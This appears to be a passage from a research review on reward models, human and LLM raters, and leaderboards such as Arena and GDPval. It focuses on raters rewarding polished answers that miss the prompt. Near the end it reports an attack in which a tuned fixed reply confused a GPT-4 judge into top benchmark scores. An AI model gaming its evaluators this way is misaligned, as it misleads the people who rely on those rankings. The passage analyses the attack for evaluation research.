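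The ties are meant to stop the model rewarding polish for its own sake. If neither answer addresses the prompt, the labels require $s(y_1) = s(y_2)$, even when one answer is longer or better formatted. But the original labels may say that raters preferred the longer of the same two answers under their own prompt. A model can satisfy both sets of labels if it counts polish only when an answer addresses the prompt:

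$$r(x, y) = m(x, y)\,[k + s(y)]$$

This model scores every mismatched answer 0, but it still gives the longer of two on-topic answers a higher score. Liu and colleagues present a proof that the added pairs remove the influence of features that don't depend on the prompt. The formula above suggests that the labels alone don't guarantee this, although the method did reduce the preference for length in their experiments.

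Training on borrowed answers also made the reward model less sensitive to an artificial cue. Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the chosen answers in the training data, and later to the start of some candidates in a Best-of-N test. A reward model with ordinary training selected candidates with the added words more often than one also trained on borrowed answers.

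The new pairs may not teach a reward model much about close mismatches. Liu and colleagues expected most of them to be too easy, so they ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept only those where its prediction was off by at least 0.2. Judging by their totals, they kept roughly 1.7 million of 4.9 million pairs, or about 35%. Ties made up six of every 14 new pairs, or about 43%, so every pair they kept could be a tie. The ordinary model may therefore have already identified nearly all of the borrowed answers as mismatches, much as Hosking and colleagues' raters did.

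The labelling rules also match answers to prompts by origin, without checking their content. If a language model responded to the question about stopping ibuprofen with a list of common side effects, the rules would treat that list as a matching answer. Liu and colleagues assume that even rejected answers are acceptable responses to their own prompts. When raters have failed to notice that an answer addresses a neighbouring question, the method keeps their mistake and adds eight pairs in which answers to that prompt, including the mistaken one, are preferred to answers borrowed from other prompts.

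### Ties under an irrelevant question

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines tied pairs with pairs made by editing answers. To make the edited pairs, a language model first lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of those qualities better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The better of the two versions is labelled as preferred.

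Next, the researchers take pairs of answers, both original and edited, and attach an unrelated question. Two answers about ibuprofen might appear under a question about the Moon. Neither is any use, so the label is a tie. For a gap of $\Delta$ between the two scores, the penalty is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\ln \sigma(\Delta) + \ln \sigma(-\Delta)]$$

which is smallest when $\Delta = 0$. It is 0.69 at that point, 0.77 for a gap of 0.8 and 1.55 for a gap of 3. Training therefore discourages the reward model from giving one irrelevant answer a much higher score than another.

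These ties don't determine $k$, since $m$ is 0 for both answers and $k$ cancels again. Only edits that change how well an answer addresses the question can provide information about $k$. An edit that makes an answer less relevant could produce a much closer mismatch than a randomly borrowed answer. For instance, a language model could replace ibuprofen's warning signs with its common side effects. But if the language model misinterprets the question as asking for common side effects, it will mislabel the pair.

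Srivastava and colleagues tested their method on RewardBench, the benchmark of answer pairs described earlier. A 9-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 2 family that compares two answers directly reached 87.8% accuracy with their method, compared with 81.2% with ordinary training and 82.5% with training on borrowed answers and the same original data. The largest gain over borrowed answers was in safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%, so most of the improvement may have little to do with whether answers address the prompt. Every version trained with some form of tie did better than a version trained on edited answers alone, which suggests that the ties help.

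### Recovering the prompt from the answer

If an answer addresses a prompt, a reader should be able to guess roughly what the prompt was. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a score.

They collected 20,000 prompts with four answers each, three of them from different language models. One program converted each answer into a list of numbers that represent features of its content, and kept the 192 strongest. Another converted each prompt into a list of its own. The researchers then trained a decoder, a simple linear formula, to predict the prompt's list from the answer's. The score is the squared error of that prediction:

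$$e(x, y) = \lVert L\,u(y) + b - v(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $u(y)$ is the answer's list, $v(x)$ is the prompt's list, and training sets $L$ and $b$. A low error means the answer gives a good indication of the prompt. Having several answers to each prompt helps because they differ in style but share the content the prompt requires.

Lu and colleagues then changed the training of the reward model. In place of the usual gap between the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$, the sigmoid function receives

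$$r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r) + w\,[e(x, y_c) - e(x, y_r)]$$

where $w$ is a fixed weight. Suppose that raters' choices call for a total of 1. If the chosen answer has the lower error and the second term is −0.5, the reward gap has to be 1.5 to make up the difference. If the chosen answer has the higher error and the term is +0.5, a gap of 0.5 is enough. The reward model therefore learns to give extra credit to answers that indicate their prompt. The decoder is no longer needed after training.

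The researchers tested the decoder on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. They had GPT-4o mini rewrite each chosen answer to be longer or more flattering. The decoder gave the original a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. But it gave the chosen answer a lower error than the rejected one only 48.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

Lu and colleagues regard the 48.7% as a good sign. They argue that the decoder adds information that human preferences don't contain, and so may help to filter out preferences that developers never wanted. This is possible, but there are at least three other explanations:

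- Both answers may have addressed the prompt equally well, leaving nothing for the decoder to find. This seems likely for mathematics, where a wrong solution is usually still an attempt at the right problem.
- The decoder may detect only the subject. A list of warning signs and a list of common side effects would both point to a prompt about ibuprofen.
- Raters may have paid little attention to relevance, so that chosen answers addressed their prompts no more often than rejected ones.

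The last explanation would matter most for human ratings, but the test offers little support for it. Only 100 of the pairs came from HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset of workers' choices. The decoder's figure for those was 53%, and with so few pairs the true figure could easily be from 43% to 63%. The figure was 46% for the safety pairs, where the better answer is often a refusal, and "I can't help with that" reveals little about the prompt. Researchers could separate the explanations by having people mark whether each answer addresses its prompt and checking whether the decoder's errors match those marks.

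The result also weakens part of the argument for the method. Lu and colleagues reason that their extra term will usually favour the chosen answer, because chosen answers tend to capture the prompt's intent better. But in the 70,000 pairs used to train the reward model, their decoder's errors were only slightly lower for chosen answers than for rejected ones.

Their most relevant experiment compares two long versions of the same answer, one of which drifts slightly off topic while remaining polite and fluent. An ordinary reward model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing. The model trained with the decoder's errors did so 64.2% of the time. Both figures are imprecise because the comparison used only the helpfulness pairs.

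Lu and colleagues warn that this method can reward an answer that is on topic but false. It can also penalise appropriate refusals, so they switched the extra term off for about 7% of training pairs where it disagreed most strongly with the label. Even so, accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for their larger model.

### Results on misleading pairs

Chat Hard is the part of RewardBench that bears most directly on relevance. It includes Zeng and colleagues' LLMBar pairs, and in many of these the worse answer is polished. All three studies report results for reward models built from the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The models' training data differed, so the figures can be compared only within a row.

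| Study | Ordinary training | Borrowed answers | Edited answers and ties | Recovering the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 51.5% | 65.6% | – | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues, comparing two answers directly | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues, scoring each answer separately | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% | – |
| Lu and colleagues | 63.4% | 68.0% | – | 68.9% |

With ordinary training, the reward models were right on 52% to 64% of these pairs, although they scored above 96% on RewardBench's easier chat pairs. Shen and colleagues' older reward models had a similar gap between ordinary pairs and Contrast Instructions. Every remedy improved on ordinary training, but none brought accuracy close to 95%, the rate at which Zeng and colleagues' own raters agreed with each other on difficult pairs.

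The improvement doesn't necessarily mean that the reward models give more weight to relevance. Suppose $k$ is 0.5 and the mismatched answer leads by 0.8 on polish, so it scores higher by 0.3. If a remedy leaves $k$ alone but halves the weight on polish, the lead shrinks to 0.4 and the matching answer scores higher by 0.1. Since LLMBar's distractors tend to be more polished, a reward model can do better on them by giving either more weight to relevance or less to polish. Pairs of equally polished answers would help to distinguish these causes.

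Borrowed answers also lowered accuracy on reasoning pairs in Liu and colleagues' study, from 94.6% to 90.6%. They suggest that prompt-free features matter less in mathematics and coding, where a program can often check the answer.

### Random errors in the labels

The remedies change the training pairs or how the reward model learns from them, but they still rely on raters' labels. Wu, who ran the earlier experiment on swapped choices, also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. He reversed a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels on the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. He then trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

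The reward margin, the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers, shrank quickly. Wu estimates that it halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Accuracy changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed.

A short calculation explains the difference. If raters prefer answer A with probability $p$ and a share $f$ of labels is reversed at random, the share of labels in favour of A becomes

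$$p' = p(1 - f) + (1 - p)f = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2f)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

For the goldfish poems, $p$ was 0.73 and the best-fitting gap was 1. Reversing 10% of the labels gives $p' = 0.68$ and a gap of 0.77, and reversing 30% gives $p' = 0.59$ and a gap of 0.37. A stays ahead until half of the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it can stay high while the gap shrinks.

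In practice, training on a limited number of noisy labels also changes which answer scores higher. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model ranked 11% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy hardly changed, so many of those reversals must have corrected wrong predictions. The correlation between an answer's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random errors may therefore make a reward model rely more on features that can be judged without the prompt, such as length, even when the errors are unrelated to length.

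The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest reward margin, the signal almost disappeared. When he reversed the 30% with the largest margin, much of it remained. Raters probably make more mistakes on close pairs, so random reversals may understate the damage from real mistakes.

### Consistent errors about relevance

Random reversals treat relevance and polish alike. Raters who overlook the prompt would instead make errors that favour polish whenever polish and relevance conflict.

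In the example of the polished mismatch and the plain matching answer, $k$ is 3 if careful raters choose the matching answer 90% of the time. Reversing 16% of their labels at random would leave 77% in favour of the matching answer, so the reward model would still score it higher. But if most raters skip the prompt and only 40% choose the matching answer, the best-fitting $k$ drops to about 0.4, and the reward model will score the mismatch higher.

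Very few wrong labels could have this effect. Suppose that 5% of pairs contain a polished mismatch and that raters choose it 60% of the time. Those wrong labels are only 3% of the total, far below the 16% at which Wu's smaller model lost half its margin. But they are most of the labels that could teach the reward model how to score a polished mismatch.

A reward model may learn from raters to favour polished answers that don't address the prompt. Testing it on more labels from the same raters won't reveal this, because those labels contain the same errors. A model that favours such answers will even appear more accurate than one that favours answers that do address the prompt. Developers would need test pairs whose correct answers don't depend on those raters, such as the pairs in the LLMBar benchmark.

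None of these studies measured how often raters make this kind of error in ordinary preference data. Wu's percentages are for randomly corrupted labels, so they can't be used as a safe limit for errors about relevance.

### Effects on the trained language model

A reward model that fails to detect mismatches between prompt and answer can do harm only if the language model sometimes produces them. Modern language models usually stay on topic, and if every candidate answer addresses the prompt, $k$ cancels in selection as it does in training. The risk comes from occasional answers to a related question that read better than the answers to the question asked.

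Selection could make such answers much more common. Suppose that 10% of a language model's answers to a prompt are polished mismatches, with $s = 2.0$, and the rest are plain matching answers, with $s = 1.2$. The chance that 16 answers include at least one mismatch is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

If $k$ is below 0.8, a mismatch gets the top score whenever the 16 answers include one, so Best-of-16 selection would return a mismatch 81% of the time instead of 10%. If $k$ is 1.2, matching answers score higher, and selection would almost never return a mismatch. Real scores vary more than this, so the shift between these outcomes would be more gradual as $k$ rises.

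Experiments have confirmed some of the steps between ratings and the finished language model. Wu used his reward models to select from up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, then judged the selected answers with the reward model trained on unaltered labels. The more labels he had reversed, the less selection helped, and with half of them reversed it was no better than picking at random. The damaged reward models' scores for the selected answers still rose with the number of candidates, because the highest of 64 scores will tend to exceed the highest of eight whatever the scores measure. However, the judging model was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so it would share any tendency those raters had to overlook the prompt.

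Liu and colleagues also used each reward model to train a language model. They had a Gemma model write five answers to each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained the Gemma model to favour the best. An LLM judge then compared the results with GPT-4's answers, with a statistical correction for length. The language model trained with the ordinary reward model won 33.5% of these comparisons, while the one whose reward model was trained with answers borrowed from other prompts won 52.5%. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416.

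This shows that changing the reward model's training can change the language model a great deal, but not that the answers became more relevant. Liu and colleagues also tried ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from quality. It reached 48.3%, more than three quarters of the improvement. Leaving out the ties made little difference, with a result of 51.7%.

It is therefore still an inference that raters' failure to notice mismatches leads language models to answer a question similar to the one asked. The studies show that reward models often fail on misleading pairs and that a language model's answers depend on the reward model. They don't trace a rater's mistake about relevance to the finished model, or count how often that model answers the wrong question. In the InstructGPT evaluations described earlier, models attempted the correct instruction more often after training.

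## Style and relevance in model rankings

Raters who don't notice that an answer ignored a condition in the prompt can also affect how models rank, even when no reward model is involved. A ranking turns thousands of choices between answers into one score per model. The score doesn't show whether a model won because it did what people asked or because its answers looked better.

### From votes to a ranking

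Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, ranks models with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that gives each model a strength, $\beta$. The predicted probability that a voter prefers model $i$'s answer to model $j$'s is

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

Software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes at once, so two models' scores can be compared even if the models were never matched directly. If A beats B in two thirds of their comparisons, and B beats C in two thirds of theirs, the formula predicts that A would beat C four fifths of the time.

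According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Arena presents the strengths as scores like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the Elo scale, a model that wins a share $W$ of its comparisons with another is ahead by

$$400 \log_{10} \frac{W}{1 - W}$$

points. A win rate of 50% means no gap, 60% means 70 points and 91% means about 400.

Unlike the reward model's formula, this one doesn't contain the prompt $x$, so the prompt can affect the ranking only by affecting how people vote.

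### Better formatting against dropped conditions

Suppose that a model called Tidy formats all its answers better than a model called Plain, but drops a condition in 10% of them. Plain never drops one. When both answers meet the prompt, voters choose Tidy's with probability $q$, because of the formatting. When Tidy drops a condition, a share $c$ of voters notice and choose Plain, and the others vote as usual. Tidy's win rate is then

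$$W = 0.9q + 0.1(1 - c)q = q(1 - 0.1c)$$

The table gives Tidy's win rate and its lead in Elo points for a strong preference for formatting ($q$ = 60%) and a weak one ($q$ = 52%).

| Voters who check | Strong preference for formatting | Weak preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% (+70) | 52.0% (+14) |
| Half | 57.0% (+49) | 49.4% (−4) |
| All | 54.0% (+28) | 46.8% (−22) |

With the weak preference, checking decides the order. Tidy leads if fewer than about 38% of voters check, and Plain leads if more do.

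With the strong preference, Tidy leads even if every voter checks, because those voters still prefer its answers on the other 90% of prompts. Whether Tidy should lead depends on which instructions it ignored. Ignoring a word limit may matter less than good formatting, but ignoring "no nuts" in a recipe request could put someone in hospital. Tidy loses at most one vote per failure, however serious the failure.

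Collecting more votes doesn't solve this problem. Arena's policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires at least 1,000 votes before a model enters the ranking. If Tidy and Plain met 1,000 times, chance could move the win rate by about 3 percentage points either way. Arena also publishes a "rank spread", the best and worst rank a model could have, given the statistical uncertainty in all the scores. More votes would narrow the spread, but if nobody checked the conditions, they would only measure Tidy's lead more precisely.

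### Confidence and length

Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone sways raters by giving language models a hidden instruction to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". In other versions, they told the models to sound unsure, use simple words or use technical language. One group of raters scored quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex each answer was. The researchers collected about 7,200 judgements of 1,500 answers.

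Overall quality correlated with assertiveness (0.68) and complexity (0.53). Raters may have scored answers more highly because they sounded sure, or good answers may have seemed more assertive. Some unsure answers were also worse. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. That answer deserves a low score whatever its tone, because it addresses a related question rather than the one asked.

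The results on factual errors are better evidence that tone misleads people, because the researchers checked some of the answers themselves. Raters missed more of the factual errors in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in unsure answers than in the models' normal answers, although the researchers found fewer.

Assertiveness had no significant effect on how often raters marked relevance errors. This weakens the claim that a confident style hides irrelevance. Relevance is usually easier to check than factual accuracy, so raters may rely less on tone when they judge it.

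The experiment could still have missed a modest effect, because relevance errors were rare. A rater who gives only an overall score might also notice that an answer drifts off topic but forgive it because the rest sounds expert.

Hosking and colleagues also estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the prompt lowered it much less, so a model that gets the user's own details wrong may lose little in a ranking based on overall scores.

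Yang and colleagues' experiment with lawyers suggested that length can also sway choices. Hosking and colleagues cite another study, in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. That study's researchers attributed the preference to ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style. People still chose the human answers most of the time, and the errors weren't necessarily failures to address the question.

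### Who votes on Arena

By February 2026, Arena (2026) had collected more than 5 million votes. Visitors learn the models' names only after voting, and Arena doesn't count votes cast once the names are shown.

Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, which is an advantage. But Arena doesn't pay them or test them first, and they lose nothing if they choose after a glance. Some may not care about the answer because they typed the prompt only to see what the models would do.

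According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), members of its community on the chat service Discord could once vote on videos made from other people's prompts. Arena's video rankings had a separate category for votes by the people who wrote the prompts. In March 2026, Arena limited all voting to prompt writers and dropped the separate category. If both groups judged the same videos, the old votes could still show whether prompt writers more often rejected a video that ignored part of the prompt.

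In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns, whose choices it considered arbitrary. A filter like this can catch someone who votes at random or always picks the same side, but probably not someone who always picks the better formatted answer, because that person will agree with many other voters. In January 2026, Arena started applying its filters more consistently and the rankings changed very little, so the votes these filters catch may have little effect on the order.

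Arena found another sign of careless voting in spring 2026. It had begun to turn 10% of its ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models, and voters in these comparisons favoured the model on the left. If each model is equally likely to appear on either side, the one on the left should win half the time. If it won 53% of the time, for example, 6% of voters could have been choosing the left whatever the answers said, while the rest judged the answers. Careful voters may also favour the left when they find both answers equally good, since these comparisons count only votes for one answer or the other.

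The same votes favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. This is harder to interpret, because voters may just have liked a familiar style, but an answer in that style may also have suited the conversation better.

Some votes can't measure whether a model did what the voter asked, because neither model was able to do it. In 2025, the popularity of an image model called nano-banana led many people to ask for pictures on Arena, including in parts of the site where models could only reply in text. Voters there could still choose the model that apologized more charmingly for not making a picture, so Arena had to filter out these requests to keep the votes from counting towards the ranking.

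In November 2025, Arena added an "Expert" ranking based on the 5.5% of prompts it classed as most specific and most demanding in reasoning. It reports that these prompts separate models more sharply. "Expert" refers to the prompts, not the voters, although people who write such prompts will often know the subject. It is unclear how often Arena's voters would agree with specialists about whether an answer met the prompt. Researchers could find out by having specialists judge a sample of the same answers and list any conditions in the prompt that the winning answer missed.

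### Adjusting for style

Arena can reduce the effect of style by adding it to the formula:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma d)$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two answers in some measurable feature, such as length or the number of headings, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes. Software estimates $\gamma$ and the models' strengths together. The ranking uses only the strengths, so wins that the feature explains don't raise a model's position. Arena used the same method to correct for the advantages of the left-hand side and of models from the same company.

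If Tidy and Plain met only each other, this method couldn't separate Tidy's formatting from its other qualities, because Tidy is always the better formatted one. Suppose, though, that votes on other models show that a formatting advantage like Tidy's is worth a 60% win rate, which makes $\gamma d$ equal to ln 1.5, or about 0.41. In the case of the strong preference for formatting, subtracting this amount gives:

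| Voters who check | Tidy's win rate before adjustment | Tidy's win rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% |
| Half | 57% | 47% |
| All | 54% | 44% |

Adjusting for style correctly ranks Plain above Tidy if some voters check that answers address the prompt. Otherwise the two models tie, even though Tidy misses a condition in one answer out of ten, because the adjustment removes the reward for formatting but can't account for failures that voters didn't notice.

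Adjusting rankings for style can also remove credit that a model deserves. If a prompt asks for a table, for example, providing one is part of addressing the prompt. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on answers from search tools differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it went back to the unadjusted formula for its search ranking while it studied the difference.

Arena also has to decide which features to measure. After its earlier work on style, it turned to emotional tone because newer models seemed more expressive than older ones. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes a similar correction for tone. Meanwhile, developers may find other features that voters like.

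Arena's rules allow a developer to test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and see the results privately. If the developer then releases the version with the highest score, it selects for whatever voters reward, which may be relevance, style or both.

In April 2025, Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that a version of its Llama 4 model on the site was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog (2025). Arena added the publicly available version to the site and now requires developers who want an early score for a forthcoming model to confirm in writing that they will release the same model. This stops developers from swapping models, but they can still tune the released model to voters' tastes.

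In June 2026, Arena launched a ranking for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. It uses votes and signs such as whether people download the files a model makes, express disapproval or have to ask again. One of its scores originally measured only whether a model fixed a mistake right after the user corrected it. Since September 30, the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so a model also gets credit for needing no correction.

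A correction is better evidence that the user compared the answer with the request than a vote is, because the user has to say what went wrong. The lack of a correction is weaker evidence of a comparison, since the user may have missed a mistake. Arena reports that the newest models need fewer corrections than others, which could mean that they make fewer mistakes, less noticeable ones or both. Arena was also still adding models to its vote-based text ranking in October 2026.

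### Experts who give reasons

Some rankings rely on experts who take much longer to judge. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 real work tasks in 44 occupations. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request, any attached files, and unlabelled work by AI models and a human professional. They ranked the work and wrote detailed reasons. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

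When the researchers grouped the reasons by type, the most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 often lacked a promised file, didn't use the data provided or were in the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting errors.

The two published versions of the paper differ on how well Claude Opus 4.1 follows instructions. The 2025 version puts it among the models that lost most often because they failed to follow instructions. In the later conference version, Patwardhan and colleagues credit it and GPT-5 with following instructions better. A 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* includes newer models, the best of which matched or beat the professionals about 74% of the time. The poster still lists failure to follow instructions as the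 main weakness across all models.

These reasons are good evidence that people notice dropped conditions when they know the field, have plenty of time and must justify their choice. Some of the failures, such as an absent file, were hard to miss. The reasons can't show how many failures the experts overlooked, because the experts could cite only the ones they noticed. Patwardhan and colleagues also gave each loss at most one label, so the count may leave out dropped conditions in work that lost mainly for another reason.

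GPT-5 followed instructions best, but Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall. Experts rated 47.6% of Claude's work as good as the human's or better, and it stood out for layout and appearance. This resembles Tidy's lead over Plain, except that the layout of a slide deck is part of what the client wants.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that neat formatting improved models' ratings even when the content was no better. It notes that models did much worse against humans on plain-text tasks, where layout can't help. But those tasks also came from different occupations, so they may have been harder for other reasons.

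An experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of formatting. They gave GPT-5 extra instructions to inspect its documents before submitting them. Stray black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The extra instructions also required GPT-5 to check its work against the request, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

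Even these experts often disagreed. Two people who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips, with a win against a tie counting as half an agreement. Vague requests explain only part of the disagreement, since experts considered 89% of the tasks well specified. When other experts re-examined GPT-5's losing work, they rated it better than the human's about 23% of the time, bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and usable but weaker in most other cases.

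This method takes too much expert time for most rankings. For each model, the researchers collected nine comparisons on each of the 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total. Each comparison took over an hour, so the comparisons for one model add up to about a year of full-time work for one expert.

### Whether LLM judges check better

OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, which is given the request, the files, two pieces of work and a rubric. It agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% agreement between experts. It agreed with them less on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that language models tend to favour their own output. These figures measure agreement on the overall verdict, so they don't show whether the grader was better or worse than the experts at noticing when an answer ignored a condition in the request.

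*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested LLM judges with "null models", programs that give the same reply to every prompt. The null models were entered in AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated ranking in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. One null model's reply was "Pick me!" Others used replies stating that the answer was accurate, relevant and complete. These replies won less than 1% of comparisons, so the judge easily detected plain irrelevance.

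The researchers then wrote a fixed reply that confused the judge about which text to compare. After automated tuning, this reply had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. It also got top scores on two other automated rankings. Its success exposed a serious security flaw, but doesn't show that the judge preferred irrelevant answers, because the reply worked by disrupting the comparison. The results also provide little evidence about people, because Zheng and colleagues assumed that human raters would never choose such replies and didn't test this.

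The adjustment for length raised the tuned reply's win rate, which was 76.9% without it. The adjustment is supposed to stop models from winning by writing more, so it gave this short reply extra credit, even though the reply was useless regardless of its length.

The judge in these tests dated from late 2023, so the 86.5% doesn't measure how current judges perform. The failure of "Pick me!" also doesn't show how the same judge would handle an answer that narrowly misses the prompt. GPT-4 often chose wrongly on Zeng and colleagues' pairs from neighbouring prompts.

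More recent models can also judge relevance differently from people. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked three people and five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which facts about a user, such as being a Java developer, should affect the answer to a prompt. The models marked 20% to 40% more facts as relevant than the people did. The models also agreed strongly with each other, so adding more LLM judges would not have corrected the error.

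In the same study, LLM judges widely rated answers that used such facts as better than generic ones, while people found them no better in 54.6% of cases. An LLM judge may therefore reward an answer for mentioning the user's job when the job is irrelevant to the question. Accepting an answer to a neighbouring question is a different failure, and developers could check a current judge for it with the two-prompt test suggested earlier for human raters, at a much lower cost.
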